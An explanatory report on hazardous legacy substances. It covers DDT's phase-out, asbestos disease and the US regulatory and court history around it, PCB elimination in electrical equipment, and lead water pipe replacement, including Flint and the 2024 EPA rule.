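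Neither Sri Lanka nor India lost DDT to a ban. Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964, eight years before the US ban, because officials thought malaria was nearly beaten. It later resumed spraying, and its mosquitoes became resistant. India never stopped using DDT against malaria, yet its cases climbed back above six million in 1976 as resistance spread and programmes weakened. The United States had already eliminated malaria when it imposed its ban, which exempted health use and exports. WHO had given up its worldwide eradication campaign in 1969, and that campaign had never covered most of tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur.

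Crichton's number is also too high. Two million a year is about equal to most estimates of all malaria deaths in that period, so for his number to be right, DDT would have had to prevent practically every one.

The claim that a ban on DDT killed tens of millions of people is false, but donors' reluctance to pay for it probably did lead to some deaths. Western aid agencies were reluctant to fund DDT in the 1980s and 1990s, and the American agency did not support it on any scale until 2006, the year WHO publicly endorsed spraying it indoors. If malaria killed about a million people a year between 1980 and 2005, and this reluctance prevented programmes that would have saved 4% of them, it led to about a million deaths. Nobody has measured that share, and it could easily be much smaller, because many countries lacked the money and staff to spray any insecticide, and malaria parasites were becoming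 resistant to the standard drug. A full estimate would also have to subtract the lives saved by keeping DDT off crops, which slowed the spread of resistance among mosquitoes.

### Who still makes and uses DDT

Even with the exemption in place, DDT production fell from 5,144 tonnes in 2001 to 3,491 in 2014, with India by far the largest producer and user, according to *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017). Three countries were still making DDT when van den Berg wrote *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* (2009). One of them, North Korea, used most of its 160 tonnes a year in farming, in breach of the treaty's terms. China used most of its output to make another pesticide, dicofol.

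India's HIL, now the only known producer, also exports DDT to southern Africa. In 2020–21 it was preparing to send 128 tonnes to Zimbabwe and 113 to Zambia, according to the trade publication PSU Watch. India had planned to stop production in 2024 but extended the date to meet export orders, The Pioneer's *Beyond DDT* reported in 2025. The government has also kept the company in business. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers' *Demand for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) shows budgeted loans to HIL of 4.9 billion rupees in 2023–24 and 1.2 billion in 2024–25, about $70 million in total. HIL also makes other pesticides, so DDT accounts for only part of this support.

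Several target dates for ending DDT use have passed. In 2013 African governments backed a plan to replace DDT by 2020, but India opposed the deadline and member countries rejected it, according to Down To Earth's *India opposes 2020 deadline for DDT ban*. In 2015 India made its own agreement with the UN to stop using DDT by 2020. DNA's *A poisoned country* welcomed the agreement but noted that most insects in India were already resistant. An opinion article summarised in KFF's *UNEP Should Work To Bring About Safe Alternatives To DDT* opposed any deadline, arguing that good substitutes would probably take decades of research.

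Health programmes have substitutes for DDT. GGKP lists 27 products that WHO has approved for indoor spraying, but 19 contain only pyrethroids, the class that failed in South Africa. One of those pyrethroids, bifenthrin, also meets the treaty's numerical thresholds for persistence and for building up in animals. The other eight products give programmes more choice than South Africa had in 2000, if they can afford them.

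According to the Stockholm Convention's *DDT* (2023), the treaty's members considered a report in 2023 on consultations about a possible phase-out plan with the 18 countries in the register. At the next conference, in spring 2025, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still needed DDT and could not phase it out that year. The members concluded that malaria control justified it "only in a few specific settings", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), but set no end date. The Stockholm Convention's *Call for information in follow-up to twelfth meeting of the Conference* (2025) urged registered countries to renew their notifications or withdraw by 31 December 2025. The members will review the need for DDT again in 2027.

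## Asbestos: a ban overturned in 1991 and a ban that survived in 2026

Asbestos is a mineral that stays in a building until someone removes it or demolishes the building, whereas DDT slowly disappears from farmland once spraying stops. The European Union and dozens of other countries have banned new asbestos. The United States tried to in 1989, lost in court in 1991, and tried again in 2024. The second ban is still in force, although no court has ruled on whether it is lawful.

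### Why asbestos was useful

Asbestos is a group of six silicate minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres. The fibres don't burn, resist most chemicals, and are strong enough to spin into cloth. Shipyards and power stations wrapped their boilers in asbestos insulation, and car makers put it in brake linings because it withstood the heat. Mixed with cement, it made cheap roofing sheets and water pipes that don't rust or rot. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has curly fibres and makes up most of the asbestos ever sold. Crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown) have straight, needle-like fibres. American consumption peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973, according to *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary (Flanagan, 2026).

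### How the fibres cause disease

Sawing, drilling and wear release asbestos fibres too thin to see. A fibre less than about 3 micrometres wide can reach the smallest air sacs of the lung, even if it is many times longer. Cells called macrophages normally clear the lungs by swallowing particles. A macrophage is only about 20 micrometres across, so it can't enclose a longer fibre, and while it tries, it leaks enzymes and reactive forms of oxygen. These scar nearby tissue and damage DNA. A fibre that doesn't dissolve can keep causing this damage for decades.

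Heavy exposure to asbestos leads to asbestosis, a scarring that stiffens the lungs. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, especially in smokers. Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman estimated in 1979 that asbestos work alone multiplied the death rate from lung cancer by about 5 and smoking alone by about 11. For insulation workers who smoked, the figure was about 53, close to the product of the two separate effects. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, can follow fairly light exposure and kills most patients within two years.

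Mesothelioma usually appears 30 to 50 years after a person first breathes the fibres. Julian Peto and his colleagues found in 1982 that insulation workers' death rate from the disease rose with roughly the third or fourth power of the years since they started work. If it rises with the third power, a worker's yearly risk is eight times as high after 40 years as after 20, and researchers who stopped counting at 20 years would find only about a sixteenth of the deaths that occur by year 40. British asbestos imports peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, but mesothelioma deaths in Britain kept rising until the 2010s, when they levelled off at about 2,500 a year.

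### From factory reports to Selikoff's insulation workers

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles were sharp and glass-like. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a dead patient who had said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom.

The first large survey came in 1930. Edward Merewether and Charles Price examined 363 British asbestos workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. Nobody with less than four years in the industry had it, but most of those with twenty years or more did. Britain then required factories to extract asbestos dust. The rules did little for the much larger number of people who installed and repaired asbestos products.

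Evidence of cancer took longer to emerge, which is consistent with the disease's latency. In 1955 Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of a factory in Rochdale. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected at national rates. The factory's owner had tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and his colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all in people who had probably breathed crocidolite. Some had never worked with it but had lived near the mines.

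Selikoff, a New York physician, studied men who used asbestos products rather than men who made them. With Jacob Churg and Hammond, he traced 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. They reported in 1964 that 255 had died by the end of 1962, 45 of them from cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 such deaths expected from national rates. Four of the men had died of mesothelioma, which is extremely rare in the general population.

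This first study did not allow for smoking, but smoking could not have produced so large a gap. If smokers have ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and 60% of all men smoke, the average man has 6.4 times a non-smoker's risk. Even if every insulation worker smoked, their death rate would be only about 1.6 times the average (10/6.4), but Selikoff found a rate nearly seven times the average. Regulators therefore had a clear sign of harm by 1964, yet American asbestos consumption rose for another nine years.

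### The 1989 ban and the "least burdensome" test

American regulators first restricted asbestos in workplaces. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit of 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, and by 1991 it had lowered the limit to 0.2. Workplace limits don't protect someone who drills into a ceiling at home, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned to the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers a chemical from manufacture to disposal. The EPA started work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in July 1989 ordered an end to nearly all asbestos products in three stages. The ban would cover flooring felt and clothing from 1990, most brakes from 1993, and pipes, shingles and the remaining brakes from 1996.

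Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the rule. Under TSCA, the EPA had to control unreasonable risks with the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection, and the statute listed the options from a total ban down to notices for customers. Judge Jerry Smith (1991) wrote in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* that the EPA had to start with the mildest option, estimate its costs and benefits, and show that it was inadequate before considering the next. The agency had only compared a complete ban with no further regulation under TSCA. It had reasoned that no exposure was free of risk, but Smith answered that Congress had not asked it to reduce the risk to zero.

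This burden was much heavier than the EPA's burden in regulating lead, where the law let it act on a significant risk, or DDT, where manufacturers had to show that their product was safe.

Smith then looked at what the EPA expected to pay for each life it saved.

| Banned product | Deaths prevented over 13 years | Cost, $ million | Cost per death prevented, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
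| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

The rule as a whole had a much lower estimated cost per life saved than most of its parts. The EPA expected it to prevent 148 to 202 deaths for $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million each. Nearly three quarters of the expected benefit came from brakes and similar products, where the cost per life saved was low. A ban limited to brakes and gaskets would have kept most of the benefit and avoided the figures that Smith found hardest to accept.

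The delay between exposure and illness distorted these sums in both directions. The EPA counted lives saved only until 2000, which made the benefits look too small, because a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than thirty years after that. The agency also discounted each life from the date of exposure, while Smith wanted it to use the date of illness. His method would place less value on preventing a disease the longer it took to appear. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death 35 years after exposure would count as 0.36 of a death (1/1.03³⁵).

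Smith also criticised the EPA for refusing to weigh the dangers of substitutes. Regrettable substitution was a fair worry. Iron and PVC pipes were the likely replacements for asbestos cement, and PVC is made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The EPA had elsewhere estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 deaths a year, though the same work suggested that strict controls could reduce this to one. Engineers commissioned by the EPA could not confirm that asbestos-free linings would stop older cars safely, because manufacturers had designed those cars' brakes around asbestos.

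The ban survived only for new uses and for products that manufacturers had stopped selling by July 1989. As Rothschild (2024) recounts, the EPA never again used the original act to try to ban a chemical already on the market, and people argued for decades about whether the law or the agency was at fault. American asbestos use still kept falling. It had already dropped by more than 90% between 1973 and the ruling, as customers worried about their health and lawsuits by sick workers drove Johns-Manville, the largest producer, into bankruptcy.

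### What Congress changed in 2016

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from TSCA. *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (Bursick and Hansen, 2025) explains the procedure that replaced it. The EPA first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering cost. If it does, the agency must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency considers costs and substitutes only when it chooses how to regulate.

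The EPA finished evaluating chrysotile under the new procedure in December 2020. By then only the chlor-alkali industry still used raw asbestos. Its plants pass electricity through salt water to make sodium hydroxide and chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant. In older plants an asbestos diaphragm keeps the two products apart. The EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) counts eight such plants, which belong to three companies and account for about a third of American capacity.

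The rule, issued in March 2024, ends the remaining uses at different times.

| Use of chrysotile | Ban takes effect |
|---|---|
| Imports of raw fibre | May 2024 |
| Replacement car brakes, oilfield brake blocks, most other gaskets | November 2024 |
| Sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | May 2026 |
| Sheet gaskets for making titanium dioxide or processing nuclear material | May 2029 |
| Chlor-alkali diaphragms | 2029 for most plants, 2036 for the last |
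| Sheet gaskets at one nuclear site | End of 2037 |

The chlor-alkali dates are far apart because a company with several plants may convert them one after another. The EPA expects the conversions to require $2.8–3.4 billion of investment. But the companies would probably have converted the plants eventually, and the newer membrane cells use less electricity. At a 3% discount rate, the agency estimates that the net effect on the industry is between a cost of $7 million a year and a saving of $1 million a year. At 7%, it estimates a net cost of $34–43 million a year.

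The EPA valued the prevented cancers it could quantify at only about $6,000 a year. If preventing a cancer death is worth $10 million, that equals well under one death prevented per century. The agency also expected other benefits, including perhaps millions of dollars a year from cleaner air as power stations burned less fuel, but the rule would still almost certainly have failed Smith's test. Its benefits were small because so few people still handled raw asbestos. Flanagan estimated that the country used 50 tons in 2025.

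### Why the 2024 ban survived

In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider parts of the rule, which it expected to take about 30 months. It wanted to know whether permanent workplace controls could replace the ban for some uses. *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* (Borst, 2025) reports that the agency dropped the plan three weeks later. Lynn Dekleva, the official who told the court about the reversal, had previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, one of the groups suing to overturn the ban.

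Those lawsuits continued, with industry associations arguing that the ban went too far and the steelworkers' union and several health groups arguing that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed them all. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled on standing, the requirement that whoever sues must show a concrete injury that the court could remedy. An association must show that at least one of its members has such an injury. The court did not decide whether the EPA had acted lawfully.

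*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes how the challengers failed to establish standing. The industry groups addressed standing in one sentence and did not prove which companies had been their members when they sued. Olin, a company that the rule directly regulates, had withdrawn its own case in May. The union described thousands of exposed workers but named none. The firefighters cited data showing that their profession has twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the judges found their claim of future harm too speculative. The court had raised standing itself shortly before the hearing, and it refused to consider evidence that the groups submitted afterwards.

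Two months earlier, on 15 September, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar rule on the merits. That rule covered methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers. According to the National Law Review, the judges held that the EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately and must take protective equipment into account when there is good evidence that workers wear it. They also accused the agency of treating almost any risk as unreasonable. They wanted the EPA to justify a ban with substantial evidence that it was necessary and a proper look at feasible alternatives. This last demand comes close to restoring the test that Congress removed in 2016.

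Those judges might well have rejected the asbestos rule. The EPA had assessed each use of chrysotile separately, so their first objection would not have applied. But in 2025 the agency had considered whether workplace controls could replace parts of the ban, and $6,000 a year is weak evidence of an unreasonable risk. Engelhardt declined to discuss what the September decision means for later cases. The National Law Review reports that the EPA has since asked a different appeals court to pause a case about trichloroethylene, another solvent, while it decides how to respond.

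### Bans elsewhere, and the countries that still mine asbestos

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. France banned asbestos in 1997, and an EU-wide ban took effect in 2005. Canada, then a large exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization about the French ban, arguing that controlled use would have been enough. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001, accepting that France could aim to stop asbestos disease altogether and that controlled use would not achieve this. The Fifth Circuit had faced much the same argument ten years earlier, but under a law that required the EPA to show first that every milder option was inadequate. Canada's last asbestos mines stopped work in 2011, and the country banned asbestos in 2018.

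Flanagan puts world mine production in 2025 at 960,000 tons, with 310,000 from Russia, 250,000 each from China and Kazakhstan, and 150,000 from Brazil. The Russian figure is probably much too low. The previous edition, USGS (2025), gave 600,000 tons for 2024, and *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Laurie Kazan-Allen, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that newer data show normal output. Kazan-Allen is a campaigner who wants production to fall, so she had little reason to spread this correction unless she believed it. With 600,000 tons from Russia, the world total would be about 1.25 million. Most asbestos now goes into cement pipes, roofing and other building materials in Asia, where the installed stock is probably still growing.

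Brazil's supreme court ruled in 2017 that mining and selling asbestos was unconstitutional, and upheld that decision in 2023. But the country's only producer is still exporting. In 2024 the state of Goiás gave the company five years to stop, starting when the two agree on a closure plan, which they had not done by September 2025.

Chrysotile causes mesothelioma and lung cancer, but producers are partly right that it differs from other asbestos. John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton estimated in 2000 that, for equal exposure, amosite carries about 100 times chrysotile's risk of mesothelioma and crocidolite about 500 times. Producers also argue that modern dust control makes chrysotile safe, but dust control in the factory does not protect a builder who later cuts an asbestos roofing sheet with a power saw.

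The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, could at least warn importing countries. Once a chemical is listed, exporters must respect each importing government's decision on whether to accept it, though the listing is not a ban. Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, but they have never listed it because a listing requires unanimity (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*). In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). Ten countries, including Russia, India and Zimbabwe, blocked the listing in 2019, according to a union alliance that supports chrysotile (International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile", *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos*, 2019).

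The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that six countries objected in May 2025 and that members postponed the question to their next meeting. In 2023 some governments had tried to bypass the veto by proposing a separate list that would bind only the countries that ratified it, much as amendments to the Montreal Protocol do. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed.

### Asbestos already in buildings

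None of these bans removes the asbestos already in buildings. The European Commission counts more than 220 million building units in the EU that predate the bans, and a large share of them probably contain asbestos. The UK Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee reported in 2022 that asbestos remained in about 300,000 non-domestic buildings. Both figures are rough because nobody has surveyed most of these buildings. Stop Carcinogens at Work's *New Guidelines for managing asbestos related health and safety risks at work* estimates that 4.1 to 7.3 million workers in the EU are exposed to asbestos.

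Removing asbestos is not always safer than leaving it in place. Intact asbestos cement releases very few fibres, but breaking it up can release many. Suppose 200 people work in an office where old asbestos keeps the air at 0.0002 fibres per cubic centimetre. Over 20 years, their combined exposure is 0.8 (200 × 0.0002 × 20). A careful contractor could prevent nearly all of that, but one who carelessly left the air at 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre for six months would cause an exposure of 1.0 (200 × 0.01 × 0.5), more than if the asbestos had been left alone for 20 years.

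Owners therefore usually do best to seal and inspect material in good condition, and to remove it when it is crumbling or when building work will disturb it anyway. But sealing only postpones the problem, because the building will eventually be demolished, and by then its owner may have lost track of where the asbestos is.

EU law focuses on the people who do this work. Since December 2025, member states have had to limit workers' exposure to 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre, averaged over eight hours, a tenth of the old limit. A worker who breathes 10 cubic metres of air in a shift could still inhale 100,000 fibres. By 21 December 2029, states must either include the thinnest fibres in the count or exclude them and lower the limit to 0.002 (Kliemt.blog, 2024). If fibre levels exceed the limit, work must stop until the employer has protected the workers. The directive also requires employers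 to look for asbestos before renovation or demolition and to favour removal over other ways of handling it, but it does not require owners to remove asbestos from every building.

Britain's Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012 set a limit of 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, averaged over four hours. Whoever is responsible for maintaining a non-domestic building must find out whether it contains asbestos, record where it is and what condition it is in, and tell anyone likely to disturb it. These duties do not cover the inside of private homes. Only licensed contractors may do the most dangerous removal work. A committee of MPs wanted all asbestos removed from non-domestic buildings within 40 years, but the government declined to set a deadline.

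## PCBs in electrical equipment and lead in water pipes

Owners can often leave asbestos in place if it is in good condition, but governments have set dates for removing lead water pipes and electrical equipment containing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). Members of the Stockholm Convention, the treaty that restricts DDT, agreed to try to take the PCB equipment out of use by 2025. A 2024 American rule gives most cities until 2037 to remove their lead pipes. The United States stopped making PCBs in the 1970s and banned new lead water pipes in 1986, so the remaining work is finding and removing old material. Both efforts are behind schedule, partly because the people responsible often don't know where the old equipment and pipes are.

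### What PCBs did in transformers

A PCB molecule is two joined rings of carbon atoms with up to ten chlorine atoms attached. PCBs barely conduct electricity and are very hard to burn. This suited them to transformers, which change the voltage of an electric current. A transformer's coils sit in a liquid that insulates and cools them. Mineral oil works but can catch fire, so engineers chose PCB fluid for transformers inside offices, hospitals and schools. Manufacturers also put PCB fluid in capacitors, which store electric charge.

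*Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) reports that factories made about 1.3 million tonnes of pure PCBs between 1930 and 1993. About 48% went into transformers, and some of the rest went into paint, window sealant and carbonless copy paper. Monsanto made more than half of the world's supply and knew soon after large-scale production began in the 1930s that PCBs were toxic.

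The Swedish chemist Sören Jensen found PCBs in wildlife in 1966 while looking for DDT. Like DDT, PCBs build up in animals, and children exposed to them in the womb are more likely to have learning difficulties. Monsanto stopped making PCBs in 1977. By then Congress had already banned their manufacture in the Toxic Substances Control Act, effective in 1979. The EPA therefore never had to show that a ban was the "least burdensome" option, which it later failed to show for asbestos. Owners could still use sealed transformers that contained PCBs.

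### How PCBs got into ordinary oil

Many transformers originally filled with mineral oil now also contain PCBs, because factories and repair shops used the same pumps, hoses and tanks for both liquids. The usual PCB fluid, askarel, was about 60% PCBs. One kilogram of it can raise 12 tonnes of clean oil to 50 milligrams per kilogram, the level above which the Stockholm Convention calls for safe disposal. Melymuk and colleagues write that dilution and poor handling turned the original 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs into 17 million tonnes of contaminated material.

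Some owners contaminated more material on purpose. In the Dominican Republic, transformer shops avoided the disposal rules by repeatedly replacing some of the fluid with mineral oil, and they sold the fluid they removed to illegal foundries. In Malawi, people poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it. Ghana reported PCB oil in beauty creams. Owners must pay to dispose of any PCBs they find, so a strict rule with weak inspection can discourage them from looking.

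### Finding, draining and destroying PCBs

Removal starts with an inventory of every transformer and capacitor that might contain PCBs. The maker's plate identifies many of the askarel units. A plate that specifies mineral oil doesn't rule out PCBs, because the oil may have been contaminated during a repair, so inspectors have to take a sample. A cheap field kit can detect chlorine, which clean mineral oil lacks, and a laboratory can then measure the PCBs. Capacitors are sealed, so inspectors usually go by the maker and date.

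Draining a transformer leaves some fluid in its coils. If a tenth stays behind, one refill with clean oil lowers the PCB concentration in a contaminated unit from 500 mg/kg to 50. An askarel unit starts at about 600,000 mg/kg and would need five refills to get below 50, each producing another tankful of waste, so replacing it usually makes more sense. PCBs also seep back out of the paper insulation, so a refilled transformer needs another test some months later.

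Operators destroy concentrated PCBs by burning them at about 1,200°C. A cooler fire can turn them into dioxins and furans, which are more poisonous. If oil is only lightly contaminated, a treatment plant can use sodium to strip the chlorine from the PCBs and return the oil to use.

### The missed 2025 date

Members of the Stockholm Convention must make "determined efforts" to identify, label and remove PCB equipment from use by 2025, and to manage the waste safely by 2028 (Harte 2025, *PCBs elimination goals under the scope of the Stockholm Convention*). A government that tries but misses these deadlines has therefore not clearly broken the treaty. In the meantime, owners of PCB equipment in populated areas must guard against electrical faults that could start a fire and check regularly for leaks, according to UNITAR, the UN's training institute.

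UNEP calculated that countries had eliminated only 17% of the contaminated material by 2016, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. Meeting the 2028 deadline would have required eliminating about a million tonnes a year. Melymuk and colleagues estimate that more than 10 million tonnes remain, which would take at least 50 years to eliminate at 200,000 tonnes a year. This estimate is rough because fewer than 60 of the convention's 182 members answered its questionnaire. Some countries may have made progress without reporting it, but many inventories leave out whole classes of equipment, so the amount remaining could well be higher.

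Of the 174 members that had submitted reports, Melymuk and colleagues could place most in one of five groups.

| State of PCB management, 2022 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Partial or preliminary inventory | 72 |
| Complete inventory, but no means of safe disposal | 23 |
| Inventory and means of disposal, but no significant progress | 11 |
| Removing and destroying PCBs | 34 |
| Finished | 23 |

In April 2025, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both goals seemed out of reach, with UNEP counting only 30% of countries as on track. Most members therefore almost certainly missed the 2025 date. The most common obstacle was incomplete inventories. Many countries had counted only transformers, or only the public electricity company's transformers, and so may have missed half of the PCBs.

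Lack of money was the other large obstacle. All the countries that had finished were rich or highly developed except Nepal, Kenya and Micronesia, and among the poorest countries only Benin, Rwanda and Uganda were making substantial progress. Projects paid for by the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, have cost about $5,000 per tonne of waste, including training. At that price, 10 million tonnes would cost $50 billion, but the fund's PCB projects have received about $450 million. Producers have contributed only through legal settlements.

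Canada and Czechia show that deadlines and inspectors can help a country sharply reduce its PCB stocks. Toronto had about 424 tonnes of pure PCBs at 455 sites in 2006. In 2008, Canada set dates for ending their use, and by 2016 the city had less than a tonne at seven sites. Czechia cut its stock of pure PCBs by about 99% between 2005 and 2016 by first removing the equipment with the most concentrated PCBs. The total recorded weight of contaminated material doubled over the same years, but this reflected better reporting, as officials had started counting small items and companies had disclosed stocks they had previously left out.

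The United States used more PCBs than any other country, but it never joined the Stockholm Convention and has no date for eliminating them. Its PCB register covers only transformers, and owners fill it in themselves. Between 1998 and 2018 the register listed about 20,000 transformers, while disposal records for the same period list more than 180,000. Owners have to register only the more contaminated units, which may explain part of the gap. The amount of pure PCBs in registered transformers fell by about 3% between 2006 and 2020.

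Most countries' inventories also leave out PCBs in paint and sealant, which remain in buildings even after a country replaces every transformer. Germany, an exception, estimated that such products still held about 12,000 tonnes of PCBs in 2013 and released 7 to 12 tonnes a year.

### How lead gets from a pipe into the water

A lead service line is a narrow lead pipe that connects a building to the water main under the street. Oxygen and chlorine in the water corrode the metal, and the corroded lead forms a crust, called scale, inside the pipe. How much lead reaches the tap depends largely on how easily this scale dissolves or flakes off. Acidic water dissolves it faster. Many utilities add orthophosphate, which combines with lead to form a scale that hardly dissolves.

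A change in treatment can undo this protection. In 2000, Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine to chloramine, a milder disinfectant that produces fewer harmful by-products. Chlorine had maintained a layer of very stable lead oxide on the pipe walls. Without chlorine, the oxide broke down, and lead in the city's tap water rose far above the federal limit for several years.

In 1986 Congress banned new lead pipe in public water systems but left existing pipe in the ground. The EPA's Lead and Copper Rule of 1991 relied mainly on water treatment. Utilities had to test taps in homes likely to have lead, and to act if the 90th percentile (the level that nine samples in ten don't exceed) was above 15 parts per billion (ppb). If a utility tests 20 homes, the third-highest result determines whether it must act, regardless of the two above it. Michigan Public's *Another SE Michigan community has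 elevated lead levels in water samples* (2026) reports that the Detroit suburb of Gibraltar found high lead in five of 20 homes in July 2026, and so exceeded Michigan's stricter limit of 12 ppb.

Utilities that stayed above the 1991 limit despite treatment had to replace 7% of their lead lines a year. But they could count a line as replaced if its water tested low enough, and after a revision in 2000 they had to replace only the part they owned.

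### Why replacing half a line can raise lead levels

In many American cities, the utility owns the service line up to the property boundary and the homeowner owns the rest. A utility that replaces only its own part has to cut the old pipe, which shakes scale loose into the water. It then usually joins the remaining lead pipe to new copper pipe. The two metals act as a weak battery where they touch in water, so the lead next to the joint corrodes faster. The EPA's Science Advisory Board concluded in 2011 that partial replacement had not reliably reduced lead levels in the water in the short term and could raise them for weeks or months.

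Suppose a lead service line adds 5 ppb of lead to a family's water, and replacing half the line would cut that to 2.5 ppb. If the replacement work raises the level to 30 ppb for three months, the family takes in as much extra lead as it would avoid over the next 30 months (25 × 3/2.5). Partial replacement would eventually reduce the family's total lead intake, but an infant living there would be over two by then. Illinois now forbids partial replacement, according to Grist's *Why is it so unusually expensive to replace lead pipes in Chicago?*, so cities there need the owner's cooperation for every line.

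### Flint

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, which was under a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. It began treating water from the Flint River to save money until a new pipeline was ready. Detroit had been adding orthophosphate, but Flint added none because state regulators wrongly told the city it could monitor the water for a year before deciding on corrosion treatment. The river water also contained much more chloride, which speeds corrosion. The old scale began to come off the pipes. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was corroding parts, but households kept drinking it for another year.

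Official testing missed the problem. The city did not know which homes had lead lines, so it took many samples from homes without them. State officials then excluded two high results, which brought the official figure below 15 ppb. Marc Edwards and his team at Virginia Tech tested 252 homes in 2015 and found a 90th percentile of about 27 ppb. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, found that the share of young children with blood lead levels of at least 5 micrograms per decilitre had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. The average American's level in 1976 was nearly three times that threshold, but researchers have since found harm at much lower levels. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015.

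Treatment can work well for decades, but only while everyone running the system does their job correctly. Cathy Bailey, who helped create Cincinnati's replacement programme, drew this lesson from Flint. Her city's treatment already coated its pipes, she says in WVXU's *Greater Cincinnati Water Works celebrates 10,000 lead service line replacements* (2026), but she thought only removing them would end the risk. Cincinnati has replaced 10,000 lines since 2018 and has about 30,000 left. To finish by 2037, it will have to roughly double its pace, from about 1,250 lines a year to 2,700.

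### The 2024 rule and the case against it

In October 2024 the EPA required nearly all water systems to replace their lead lines within ten years, regardless of their test results. The ten years start in late 2027, and a few cities with very large numbers of lead lines have more time. The rule also lowers the lead level at which water systems must take other action, from 15 to 10 ppb. The agency estimated that each year the rule would protect up to 900,000 infants from low birth weight and prevent up to 1,500 premature deaths from heart disease.

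The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, sued, arguing that the EPA has no authority over the part of a pipe on private land and that a ten-year deadline is not feasible because utilities can't find enough workers. The Trump administration has repealed many pollution rules but is defending this one. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026), the EPA replied that utilities have enough control over the whole pipe to replace it, and that data from dozens of utilities show the vast majority could finish in time. The agency also told the court that the old reliance on treatment and monitoring had "failed to prevent system-wide lead contamination and widespread adverse health effects".

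The same association won a case over private pipes in 1994, when the same court threw out an earlier EPA definition of "control" because the agency had not given the public proper notice of it. That ruling led to partial replacements. This time the EPA did give notice, so the judges will probably have to decide what the law allows. If the association wins on this point, cities could still replace whole lines voluntarily, but the federal deadline would lose most of its force.

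The utilities' argument about labour is stronger than it appears from the EPA's figures. One utility may well be able to finish in ten years, but thousands will be hiring plumbers and excavators at once. Focal News' *Chicago Has Replaced Just 4% of Its Lead Pipes* (2026) describes a report by Senator Tammy Duckworth, which estimates that more than 4 million lead lines remain and that the country must replace over 400,000 a year to meet the deadline, about four times the present rate.

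The court heard arguments on 30 September 2026, according to *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) by NRDC, an environmental group that is defending the rule in the case. The engineering firm CDM Smith advises utilities that the rule stays in effect during the court's review, and cities were still working to the 2037 deadline in early December. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that the EPA issued guidance in August on finding and replacing the pipes, despite objections from environmental activists. Some activists had feared that the agency would use its promised "flexibilities" to create loopholes.

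### Finding the pipes

Utilities have until November 2027 to update their inventories of service lines. Thousands of water systems still had not located their lead pipes in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026). Middletown, Ohio, has about 21,000 service lines and estimates that 4,072 of them are lead, based on the age and construction of the houses. WVXU's *About 20% of Middletown’s water service lines likely contain lead* (2026) reports that the only way to be certain is to see the pipe, which usually means digging. The city checked 200 lines in 2024, and at that rate it would need about 20 years to check the suspected ones.

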